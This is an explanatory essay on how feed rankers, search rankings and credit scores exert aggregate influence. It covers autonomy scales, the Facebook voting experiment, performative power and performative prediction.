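# The aggregate influence of AI systems that rank, recommend and classify without making autonomous decisions

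## Ranking, recommendation and classification, and how autonomy is graded

A ranking system is software that scores items and shows them in order of score, as search engines do. A recommender system is a ranking system that chooses items for a particular user, usually by predicting that user's behaviour, as social media feeds and video sites do. A classifier is a model that assigns a person or an item to a category, such as spam, or gives a score used to assign one, such as a credit score. A system's operator is the company or public body that runs it and sets its objective.

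Most of these systems leave the next step to a person, such as a reader who opens a post or scrolls past it, or a loan officer who approves or refuses a loan. Scales that grade AI by how much it does without human approval therefore tend to put rankers and classifiers near the bottom. But a single ranker can set the reading order for hundreds of millions of people. Its aggregate influence is the total change it causes across all of them, even if the effect on each person is small.

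### From candidate posts to a feed

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published parts of its code several times since March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* said the 2023 release was the first time a major social media platform had published its formula for scoring engagement. The sequence of steps has stayed the same across releases, though the details have changed each time.

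When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version collected roughly 1,500 per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 for the 2025 version. The May 2026 version uses a similarity search to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, according to X's documentation (X, 2026). One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Simple rules then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts that are too old, which in the 2025 code meant older than 48 hours.

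A model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining candidate post. Most are favourable, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering over the post or following its author. The four unfavourable actions are marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. Such recorded behaviour is called engagement. The model learns from the sequence of posts the user has previously liked, replied to and shared. It scores each candidate separately, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the pool.

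The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p* is the predicted probability of one kind of action and *w* is the value the operator assigns to that action. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The software then adjusts the scores, for instance to stop one author from filling the page. The 2025 code also lowered the scores of replies and of posts from accounts the user did not follow. With the default settings, each of these two reductions multiplied the score by 0.75, so a reply from an account the user did not follow kept 0.5625 of its score. The software then sorts the candidates, keeps the top ones and mixes in advertisements.

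Changing the weights can change the order of posts even when the model's predictions about the user stay the same. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives post A a 1% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 10% of a like, and gives post B 0.2%, 3% and 25%. Post A scores 0.205 and post B 0.182, so A appears first. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and nothing else changes, A scores 0.120 and B 0.165, so B appears first.

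X did make that cut to the reply weight in the configuration it published in August 2026, but the example exaggerates its effect because A and B were close to begin with. When Li and Gao applied the new weights to their own reconstruction of the ranker, using posts from the 2024 US election, the old and new orderings had a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean no change. A change to one weight can matter a good deal for a particular post while hardly affecting the feed as a whole.

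Li and Gao usefully distinguish these two stages. The first, estimating how a user will react, produces a forecast that can be right or wrong. In the second, the platform judges how much each reaction is worth. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that the August configuration counts copying a post's link as 40 times a like. Such values change often. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one X user's commentary on the public code, lists five successive weights for a predicted "not interested" click between August and December 2026, running from −43.2 to −55.72. If that reading of the code is right, people at X changed this weight four times in about four months.

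Because the engagement formula is a sum, a large amount of one reaction can make up for the absence of another. Under the 2023 weights, 27 expected likes were worth one expected reply. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts linking to unreliable sources, which draw more quick reposts and fewer replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46.4% on high-credibility ones. In their simulation, a rule that held back a post's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotes cut the low-credibility share of exposure by 5 to 8% at the settings they favoured. The rule did not require better predictions, because it changed only how they were combined. The reduction is modest and comes from a rebuilt ranker with simulated users, not from X itself.

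Classifiers also work inside the feed. In the 2025 code, X's language model Grok could label each post, and four filters could then remove posts labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Readers can still reach a low-ranked post by scrolling, but a filtered post does not appear in the feed at all. Bekavac and Mayer found that these filters were off by default in the released code, and the release did not include the settings X actually used. It also did not define "spam" or "low quality", so outsiders could see how the filters used the labels but not how the model assigned them.

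### From a credit score to a loan officer

A credit score comes from a statistical model fitted to records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and whether they repaid. The model estimates a new applicant's probability of default, which the lender usually converts into points. The lender then sets cut-offs. It commonly approves applicants above one score, refuses those below another and sends those in between to a loan officer, who sees the score alongside the rest of the file and can depart from it within limits the lender has set. Judges, nurses and welfare caseworkers receive risk scores in much the same way.

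The cut-off has the same role as the weights in a feed. If a lender raises its minimum score from 620 to 640, applicants who score between the two are refused a loan, even though the model's estimates for them haven't changed.

Both the officer and the reader of a feed are "in the loop", but only the officer can check the machine's work, by comparing the score with the file. The reader normally sees neither the scores nor the thousand or so candidates that were not selected.

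### How people grade autonomy

The best-known scale has ten levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set it out in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revisited it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself and informs the person less at each level, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

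A single scale of automation leaves out a good deal, and the 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues was partly an attempt to correct this. It splits any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. A feed ranker gathers and analyses posts almost fully automatically but leaves the reader to choose and act. A credit score automates much of the analysis. The four functions describe a system better than any single number, but the single scale became more popular. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, according to the STS Roundtable, a network concerned with sociotechnical design. The Roundtable gives the driving levels of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) as an example of the scale's lasting influence.

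Those driving levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 car has one assistance function and a Level 2 car combines several, but the driver stays engaged at both levels. A Level 3 car drives itself under some conditions but may hand control back to the driver. A Level 4 car needs no driver under its specified conditions, and a Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere.

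Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels to AI agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and measure it against a "principal", the person or group directing the system:

- **A.0:** the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1:** it performs a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees all the others.
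- **A.2:** it performs a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged, ready to take over.
- **A.3:** it performs most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical points.
- **A.4:** it performs all tasks by itself in certain circumstances.
- **A.5:** it performs all tasks with no oversight or control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at autonomy level A.1, whose actions are predictable and tightly constrained, while a system at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

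*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it in five levels according to the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator (the person directing the software, not the company running it), who does the planning and calls for help when needed. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and at level 3 a consultant who gives feedback on work that the agent leads. At level 4 the user only approves consequential steps or clears obstacles, and at level 5 the user is an observer with an off-switch.

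Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they understand broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs constantly in the background, handling large volumes of sums without supervision. They rate it low in agency and high in autonomy. A feed ranker seems similar, because it can do only a narrow range of things and nobody checks the individual results.

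*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a research proposal for managing the risks of AI agents at financial institutions, grades autonomy on another scale, from 1 to 5. At 1, a human approves every action; at 3, someone reads the combined logs once a day; at 5, no human reviews individual actions. The proposal scores impact separately, from 1 to 10. Making recommendations to a human with the authority to make consequential decisions scores 5, and having direct write access to a credit decision engine, with no human confirmation, scores 10.

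### Efficacy: acting through people

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate autonomy from efficacy, which is a system's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. They grade efficacy by combining the degree of impact with the type of environment. A simulated environment is a closed space such as a game. In a mediated environment, the system can influence the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs and act on them. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly.

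| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained: local and temporary effects | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial, lasting change | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

At equal impact, then, a system that works through people is graded one step below a system that acts physically. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The lower grade is sensible because the physician can reject a bad suggestion, while a dose already given is hard to reverse.

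Feed rankers belong in the middle column, and so do credit scores, at least while an officer makes the lending decision. If their effects are local and temporary, they rate E.2, the level Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give to ChatGPT-3.5. If they produce lasting change, they rate E.3, and with something close to full control over their environment they would reach E.4, the same level as a Waymo self-driving car. Having a human intermediary therefore lowers the rating only slightly, and the choice of row matters more. The row is hard to choose for a ranker because the definitions do not settle what counts as its environment. Its effect is probably minor if the environment is one user's evening on the app, but it might not be if the environment is a country's news reading.

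Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix has no row or column for the number of people affected. In a footnote, they name "scale of impact", along with speed of action and reversibility, as a dimension that could improve it. They later remark that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users produces "dramatic spikes in efficacy". They therefore treat reach as a cause of efficacy but don't explain how to count it in the matrix.

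### Which decision?

A feed ranker gets two different grades on each autonomy scale, depending on what one takes the decision to be. The same is true of a credit score when the lender removes the loan officer and automatically refuses applicants who score below the cut-off.

| Scale | Feed ranker: deciding what to read | Feed ranker: deciding the order | Credit score read by an officer | Credit score with automatic refusal |
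|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation | 3 | 7 or higher | 4 | 7 or higher |
| Driving levels, by analogy | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Five user roles | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| A.0 to A.5 | A.1 | A.4 or A.5 | A.1 | A.4 or A.5 |
| Scale proposed for finance, 1 to 5 | 1 | 3 to 5 | 1 | 4 or 5 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The driving levels were not designed for text on a screen, and the zeros rest on a comparison with a blind-spot warning, which informs the driver and leaves the car at Level 0. On the scale proposed for finance, the order of a feed gets a 3 if staff review the combined results every day and a 5 if nobody reviews individual orderings. Ordering posts is a single automated task, so a strict reader of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could leave the ranker at A.1 even though it runs unsupervised around the clock.

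The difference between the second and third columns is much larger than any of these quibbles. If the decision is what to read, believe or share, the user makes it. The ranker only shortens the list, and the user can scroll past items, search or leave. But if the decision is which of 1,500 posts go at the top of the screen, the software makes it alone. No employee approves the order before it appears, and the user cannot choose a post that was never shown.

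People also make decisions before the ranking happens. Someone at X chose a weight of 13.5 for a reply and someone later chose 5.0, just as someone at a bank chooses the cut-off. These decisions involve no machine autonomy, and each applies to everyone at once. The people who make them do not fit easily into the roles the autonomy scales define. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a feed is the reader opening the app, not the company that set the weights. A loan applicant also falls outside this definition, because the lender requests the score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "principal" fits the company better, but the company does not oversee individual rankings.

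The scales still suit their main purpose. Someone deciding where to put a human check needs to know whether a system can complete a harmful action before anyone can stop it, and a level of autonomy answers that directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that systems gain autonomy only as external direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. An AI agent with access to a bank's payment system deserves more concern in this respect than a list of suggested videos. But an approval step can offer little protection. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple click from its user to start earning revenue by itself carries much the same risk as one that needs no click, although the two sit at different levels. They also worry about users who approve without looking.

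All these scales describe the human's part in one task, action or request. Narayanan and Nagaraj's impact score is similarly limited to the most harm that could follow from one incorrect output. A ranker with a thousand users would get the same autonomy level as one with half a billion, provided the users' part in each session was the same. The same would be true of a scorecard used by one village lender and one used by every bank in the country. Scales applied to one decision at a time may therefore not measure the combined effect of billions of decisions.

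## How small effects on many people add up

Suppose 10 million people each choose between two options, A and B, and would split evenly if left alone. One ranking system serves all of them and shows A slightly more favourably, which raises each person's chance of choosing A from 50% to 50.5%. On average, A gains 10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 choices, so the ranking changes the choice of only one person in 200. The count also varies by chance. For *N* independent even choices, the standard deviation (the usual measure of typical variation) is half the square root of *N*, or about 1,600 here. The shift caused by the ranking is about thirty times as large.

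Now suppose the same 10 million people rely on 10,000 editors, with 1,000 readers each. Every editor leans by the same half a percentage point, but each leans towards A or B independently at random. Each editor therefore adds about five choices to A's total or takes about five away. Most of these shifts cancel, leaving a typical net shift of 5 × √10,000 = 500 choices, which is a hundredth of the shared ranking's effect and less than a third of the chance variation.

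### What the total depends on

If *M* independent sources of equal size serve *N* people and each moves its own readers by *d*, the typical net shift is *Nd*/√*M*. Doubling either the number of people reached or the effect per person doubles this shift. Dividing the same audience among more sources reduces it, but only by the square root of the number of sources.

The formula holds only if the sources are independent, and human editors often aren't. If 55% of the 10,000 editors leaned towards A, perhaps because they all read the same news agency, A would gain about 5,000 choices, ten times the typical figure for random leanings. A single recommender system, meanwhile, can change many individual choices without changing the total, if it moves half its users towards A and the other half towards B.

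These effects also add up when people choose repeatedly. Over ten separate choices, such as what to read on ten different days, the shared ranking adds 500,000 choices to A's total. The editors' typical shift grows to 5,000 if each editor keeps the same leaning throughout, but only to about 1,600 if they draw new leanings at random each day. Repeated exposure before a single choice, such as a vote, doesn't add up in the same way, because each person votes only once and the tenth reminder to vote probably does less than the first.

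Effects of this size are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a shift of half a percentage point at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups. With 1,000 in each, they would usually miss it. A null result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence against a large total effect across a large platform. Even when a very large experiment finds a statistically significant effect, the change per person can be very small.

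### The Facebook voting experiment

Facebook had enough users to detect a small effect. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reported a trial that covered every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million of them saw a message at the top of their News Feed encouraging them to vote. The message had a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

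The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw nothing. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The version without faces made no measurable difference to turnout.

Friends of the recipients also voted more. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 through friends. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14% of the voting-age population. They counted only users whom they could match to a voting record, so the real number may be higher. But the estimate for friends is less certain than the direct one. When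 they randomly reshuffled who had received each message, 95% of the results for close friends fell between −0.181 and 0.174, and the top of that range is not far below the 0.224 they observed. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

Bond and colleagues pointed out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Comparing the message's effect with that margin needs care, because the message favoured no party. Florida has about 6% of the US population, so its share of the 340,000 extra votes would be roughly 20,000. If those split 51 to 49, one side would gain about 400 net votes. If Facebook had shown the message only to one party's supporters, it would have reached about half as many people and produced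 perhaps 10,000 extra votes, most of them for that party.

The experiment also tested a banner, so it doesn't measure how much the ordering of posts affects people. It is still good evidence that a tiny effect per person can add up to many real actions.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how much an operator can change a population by changing its algorithm. The name comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter the outcomes they predict. To use the measure, an investigator first chooses a population of *n* people, a set *F* of changes the operator could make, some data *z* about each person (hours spent watching a type of video, for instance) and a way of measuring the distance between two values of *z*. Performative power is then

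*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s data under the current algorithm, and *z*(*u*, *f*) is what the data would be if the operator made the change *f*. The sum runs over all *n* people, E is the expected value, and "sup" (supremum) is, roughly, the largest value that any change *f* in the set *F* can produce. The result is the furthest that any one of these changes would move the average person.

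In the example of the 10 million choices, let *z* be a person's probability of choosing A. The operator's performative power *P* is then at least 0.005, because it has a ranking that would change everyone's *z* by that much. This holds even if the operator never uses that ranking, since *P* measures what an operator could do.

*P* is an average, so a site with a thousand users can score as high as one with a billion. Getting a total requires multiplying by the number of people or defining the population as the whole public. Each of the 10,000 editors has a power of 0.005 over their own readers, but only 0.0000005 over all 10 million people. Distances are also never negative, so a recommender system that pushes half its users towards A and half towards B scores 0.005 even though the overall count doesn't change. *P* therefore measures how much people's behaviour changes, but working out which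 side gains also requires tracking direction.

Hardt and colleagues worked out how competition affects the measure. If equal firms split the users at random, each firm's power is a monopoly's power divided by the number of firms. If the firms collude, their combined power equals the monopoly's, much as it would if all the editors agreed to favour A. In another of their models, people spend effort or money changing their own characteristics to pass a classifier, and competition between just two firms with interchangeable services reduces each firm's power to zero. That model assumes people always go to the firm that offers them more, but members of a social network can't switch so freely because their friends would have to move too.

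When performative power is low, an operator also gains little from steering, or improving a model's results by changing the population instead of predicting it better. Hardt and colleagues proved that steering can reduce a model's average error by at most 4*LP*, where *P* is performative power and *L* reflects how sharply the error responds to changes in the data.

### A lower bound from display position

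Outsiders can't try every ranking a company might deploy, but they can find a minimum for *P* by measuring the effect of one change, because *P* is the largest effect of any possible change. Hardt and colleagues chose a simple change, swapping the top two items for every user at once. They defined the causal effect of position, *β*, as the resulting change in the share of viewers who pick the item that was originally on top, and proved that *P* ≥ *β*.

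They took their figures from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. That study compared advertisements whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-off for the first slot, so position was almost the only difference between them. Being first instead of second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average of 0.0233. If each search counts as one viewer, *P* is at least 0.0048, close to the half a percentage point in the invented example. Across 10 million searches, that would add 48,000 clicks.

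The proof assumes no interference, meaning that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another clicks. This is reasonable for search advertisements but doubtful for a social feed, where people pass posts on to each other. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), adds that showing large performative power requires applying the change to the whole population at once, which the operator of a shared ranking can do with one update.

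### Rearranging real search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how a search result's position affects clicks on Google and Bing, without either company's help. Their Chrome extension hid each results page as it loaded, applied a randomly assigned arrangement and then showed the page, all in about 40 milliseconds. Participants who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants. The researchers discarded each person's first four days and any clicks on pages the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

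The experiment used six arrangements besides the normal page. Three swapped pairs of results, one hid the shopping boxes (panels of product listings), one hid both the boxes and the advertisements at the top, and one hid both and also swapped the first two results. The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding a box by comparing pages as Google served them with pages from which the extension had removed the box.

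| Change on Google | Searches | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| First and second results swapped | All | First result falls from 43% to 24% of clicks, a loss of 44% |
| First and third results swapped | All | First result falls by 27 points, more than half its clicks |
| Second and third results swapped | All | Second result loses 39% of its clicks |
| Shopping box added | Those with a box | First result loses 23% |
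| Advertisements and box added | Those with a box | First result loses 44% |
| Box added, first result moved to second | Those with a box | First result loses 53% |
| Advertisements and box added, first result moved to second | Those with a box | First result loses 66% |

On Bing, the researchers tested only swapping the first two results. The effect seemed larger there, but they had too few clicks for a precise estimate. On Google, searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of the data, so the last four rows describe an unusual kind of search.

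These effects are much larger than half a percentage point. In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks. But relevance mattered too, as Google's original first result received more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

The researchers personally contacted the people who took part, so the results are weak evidence about Google users in general. The European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks for a two-position drop in the United Kingdom, which gives the results some support. The experiment also made only small changes, which participants probably didn't notice. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation of Google had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. An operator that made its rankings much worse might therefore lose some of its users and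 some of its power.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues applied these figures to a hypothetical business whose website gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those when it ranks first or second. They used the 66% loss for the first position and assumed a somewhat smaller loss for the second. Small changes in arrangement could then affect about a third of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.33). However, this estimate uses the largest effect in the table, which came from searches with a shopping box.

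### Clicks, beliefs and welfare

A click shows that someone opened a page, but not whether they read or believed it. To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them, as they have done in several experiments on feeds and search results.

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) analysed a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied its rankings. Position affected which options people looked at, but once they had looked, it didn't affect what they bought. Position can still matter a great deal to a hotel without changing customers' judgement, because people don't book hotels they never look at. Ursu valued the average effect of position at $1.92, less than earlier estimates made without experimental data.

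The effect on welfare can differ between the people who click and the sites they visit. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States for a two-week experiment with a browser extension. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google often shows with its search results. In searches that would normally trigger a summary, people clicked on 0.38 unpaid results per search with the summary and 0.61 without it. The summaries therefore cut publishers' visits from these searches by 38%, a figure later revised to 39.8%. Yet the people who went without summaries reported no difference in how easily they found information or in the quality of the results, so searchers apparently neither gained nor lost. Click counts alone don't measure searchers' experience, though a survey after two weeks is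 only a rough measure of welfare.

Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate concepts and regard high performative power as a sign that a market deserves further investigation. To use performative power to assess harm, an investigator has to choose data that matter to the people concerned and a distance measure that reflects how much better or worse off they are.

### Scale that is more and scale that is different

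Legal scholars have also asked whether many small effects can add up to something new. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, argue that lawmakers and judges usually think of scale only as "more". They distinguish "scale is more", where an activity has the same kinds of effects as before but larger, whether or not the growth is proportional, from "scale is different", where new kinds of effects appear. Their clearest example is herd immunity, because a population with 80% of the necessary vaccinations does not have 80% of herd immunity. Network effects are another, because people join a large social network mainly for the other people on it.

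McKenna and Hartzog describe four ways in which greater scale can make a harm different in kind. An activity may begin to affect other people, as when a company uses data about some individuals to make predictions about everyone who resembles them. It may create new problems, as when so many employers adopt the same biased system that it shuts people out of a whole career. It may undermine earlier assumptions about costs and benefits, since one manipulative button seems trivial until such buttons are everywhere. And remedies may stop working, as privacy notices did once there were too many for anyone to read. McKenna and Hartzog exclude cases in which only the legal response changes. Harm that grows large enough to justify a new law is not different in kind for that reason alone.

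By this test, the 50,000 extra choices are a case of "more", because every additional reader adds the same 0.005 of a choice. A penalty of a fixed sum per person would grow at the same rate. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom McKenna and Hartzog discuss, objects to such penalties because a platform with a billion users may be more than a hundred times as powerful as one with ten million. A more basic problem is that a court might consider half a percentage point too small to count, and the total penalty would then be zero even with 10 million readers.

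The gain does become more predictable, however, as the number of readers grows. With 1,000 readers, the expected gain of five choices is too small to distinguish from chance variation of about 16. With 10 million, the gain is about thirty times the variation, so an operator could count on it in advance, even though the individual choices are of the same kind as before.

If the choices are votes, the effect must also reach a threshold to change who wins, much as immunity in a population must reach a threshold to produce herd immunity. A candidate who gains 80% of the votes needed to overtake a rival still loses. Scale matters less here than it seems, because the threshold depends on the margin. Five votes can decide an otherwise tied election among 1,000 people, while 50,000 votes cannot decide an election among 10 million people if the margin is 20 points.

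The hundredfold difference between the shared ranking and the 10,000 editors arises because one operator sets the ranking's direction for everyone. McKenna and Hartzog's distinction doesn't explain this difference. They define scale as the relationship between the amount of an activity and its costs and benefits, and the amount is the same in both cases, with 10 million people each moved by half a point. A regulator who looked only at the number of people affected would miss how concentrated control is.

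Scale makes a clearer difference when people respond to each other, which the invented example rules out by making every choice independent. In the Facebook experiment, most of the estimated extra votes came from the friends of people who saw the message. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) presents a theoretical model of users who want to coordinate with others but can't see how the platform selects whose behaviour they observe. In the model, the platform raises collective action by showing more of the users who are most inclined to act, and lowers it by showing more of the least inclined. Adding up effects on isolated individuals would miss this influence, although its strength on real platforms has yet to be measured.

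People's responses can also reduce an effect. McKenna and Hartzog note that once a harmful practice becomes normal, people may have reason to develop defences they would not bother with if it were rare. Readers who learn that a popular ranking favours A may begin to discount it, and the effect per person would then shrink as the audience grew.

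## Feedback between a model and the data it learns from

When a ranking changes what people click, it also changes the click records that the operator uses to train the next version of the model. In this feedback loop, a small initial effect can grow, cancel itself out, or settle at a level where the model passes every accuracy test even though its predictions partly caused the outcomes they match.

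### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose a video site predicts the chance *θ* that a user will watch a certain video. The higher the prediction, the more prominently the site displays the video, and people are more likely to watch a video they can easily see. In this invented example, the true chance of watching is

*p*(*θ*) = 0.3 + 0.5*θ*

If the site predicts 0, 30% of users watch, and the same 30% would watch if it made no prediction. If it predicts 1, 80% watch.

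Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner retell the argument in their survey, *Performative Prediction*. Plotting the forecast along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side gives an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. That line must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. In the video example this happens at 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

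Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in a 2020 paper also called *Performative Prediction*. The standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of data that would result from deploying each possible model *θ*. In the example, *D*(*θ*) is a population in which a share 0.3 + 0.5*θ* watches the video. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

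PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *z* is one person's data and *ℓ* is the model's error on it. The map can also describe changes in people's characteristics, as when loan applicants close a credit line to improve their scores. But it assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the operator deploys it, so it leaves out habits that build up over months and remain after the model is gone.

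### Where retraining leads

If the site starts by predicting 0, 30% of users watch, and the prediction that best fits the new data is 0.3. Once the site deploys that prediction, 45% watch, so the next round of training gives 0.45, and the one after that gives 0.525. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

| Prediction | Share who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
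| 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 52.5% | 0.255 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

At 0.6 retraining changes nothing further. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that no other model has a lower error on the data this one produces:

*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimises E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ)

An auditor would find nothing wrong with the stable model, because it predicts that 60% of users will watch the video and 60% do. The auditor could not tell from these data that only 30% would have watched without the model. The 30% comes from an invented example, and a real site would have to stop promoting the video to some randomly chosen users to find the equivalent figure. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not include the case in which nobody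 deploys a model, so it leaves the effect of deploying a model rather than none undefined.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining is sure to reach a stable model. Their condition uses three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, *ε*:** how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. They measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it travels, that turns one distribution into the other.
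- **Strong convexity, *γ*:** how steeply the error curves upwards on either side of its minimum.
- **Smoothness, *β*:** how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the model change.

If

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In words, the population must respond to the model weakly enough that each round of retraining corrects more than it disturbs. In the video example the sensitivity is 0.5. For squared error *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the limit is 1 and the distance halves each time, as in the table.

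Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. This limits where the theorem applies in practice, because most large recommender systems run on neural networks, whose errors are generally not strongly convex in the networks' parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines stability for this case by assuming that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

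### Learning and steering

The stable model in the example does not have the lowest possible error. The average squared error works out at

PR(*θ*) = *p*(*θ*)(1 − *θ*)² + (1 − *p*(*θ*))*θ*² = 0.3 − 0.1*θ*

so it keeps falling as the prediction rises. Predicting 1 for everybody gives 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the stable point. That prediction is wrong about one user in five, but it pushes the share who watch up to 80%, and a population that splits 80 to 20 is easier to predict than one that splits 60 to 40. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest performative risk performatively optimal.

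Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the risk into two parts. If *φ* is the model now in use and *θ* is its replacement, then

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The first term is the new model's error on today's data, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the new model changing the population, and an operator that makes the bracket negative is steering. If the site moves from 0.6 to 1, the first term is 0.40, much worse than the present error of 0.24. The bracket is −0.20, which brings the total down to 0.20, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

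The same split explains why tests on past data can mislead an honest operator. Suppose the site in the example considers replacing its first prediction of 0 with 0.3. The new prediction has an error of 0.21 on the existing data. After deployment, the error is 0.27 because more people watch, which brings the outcome closer to 50/50, where it is hardest to predict.

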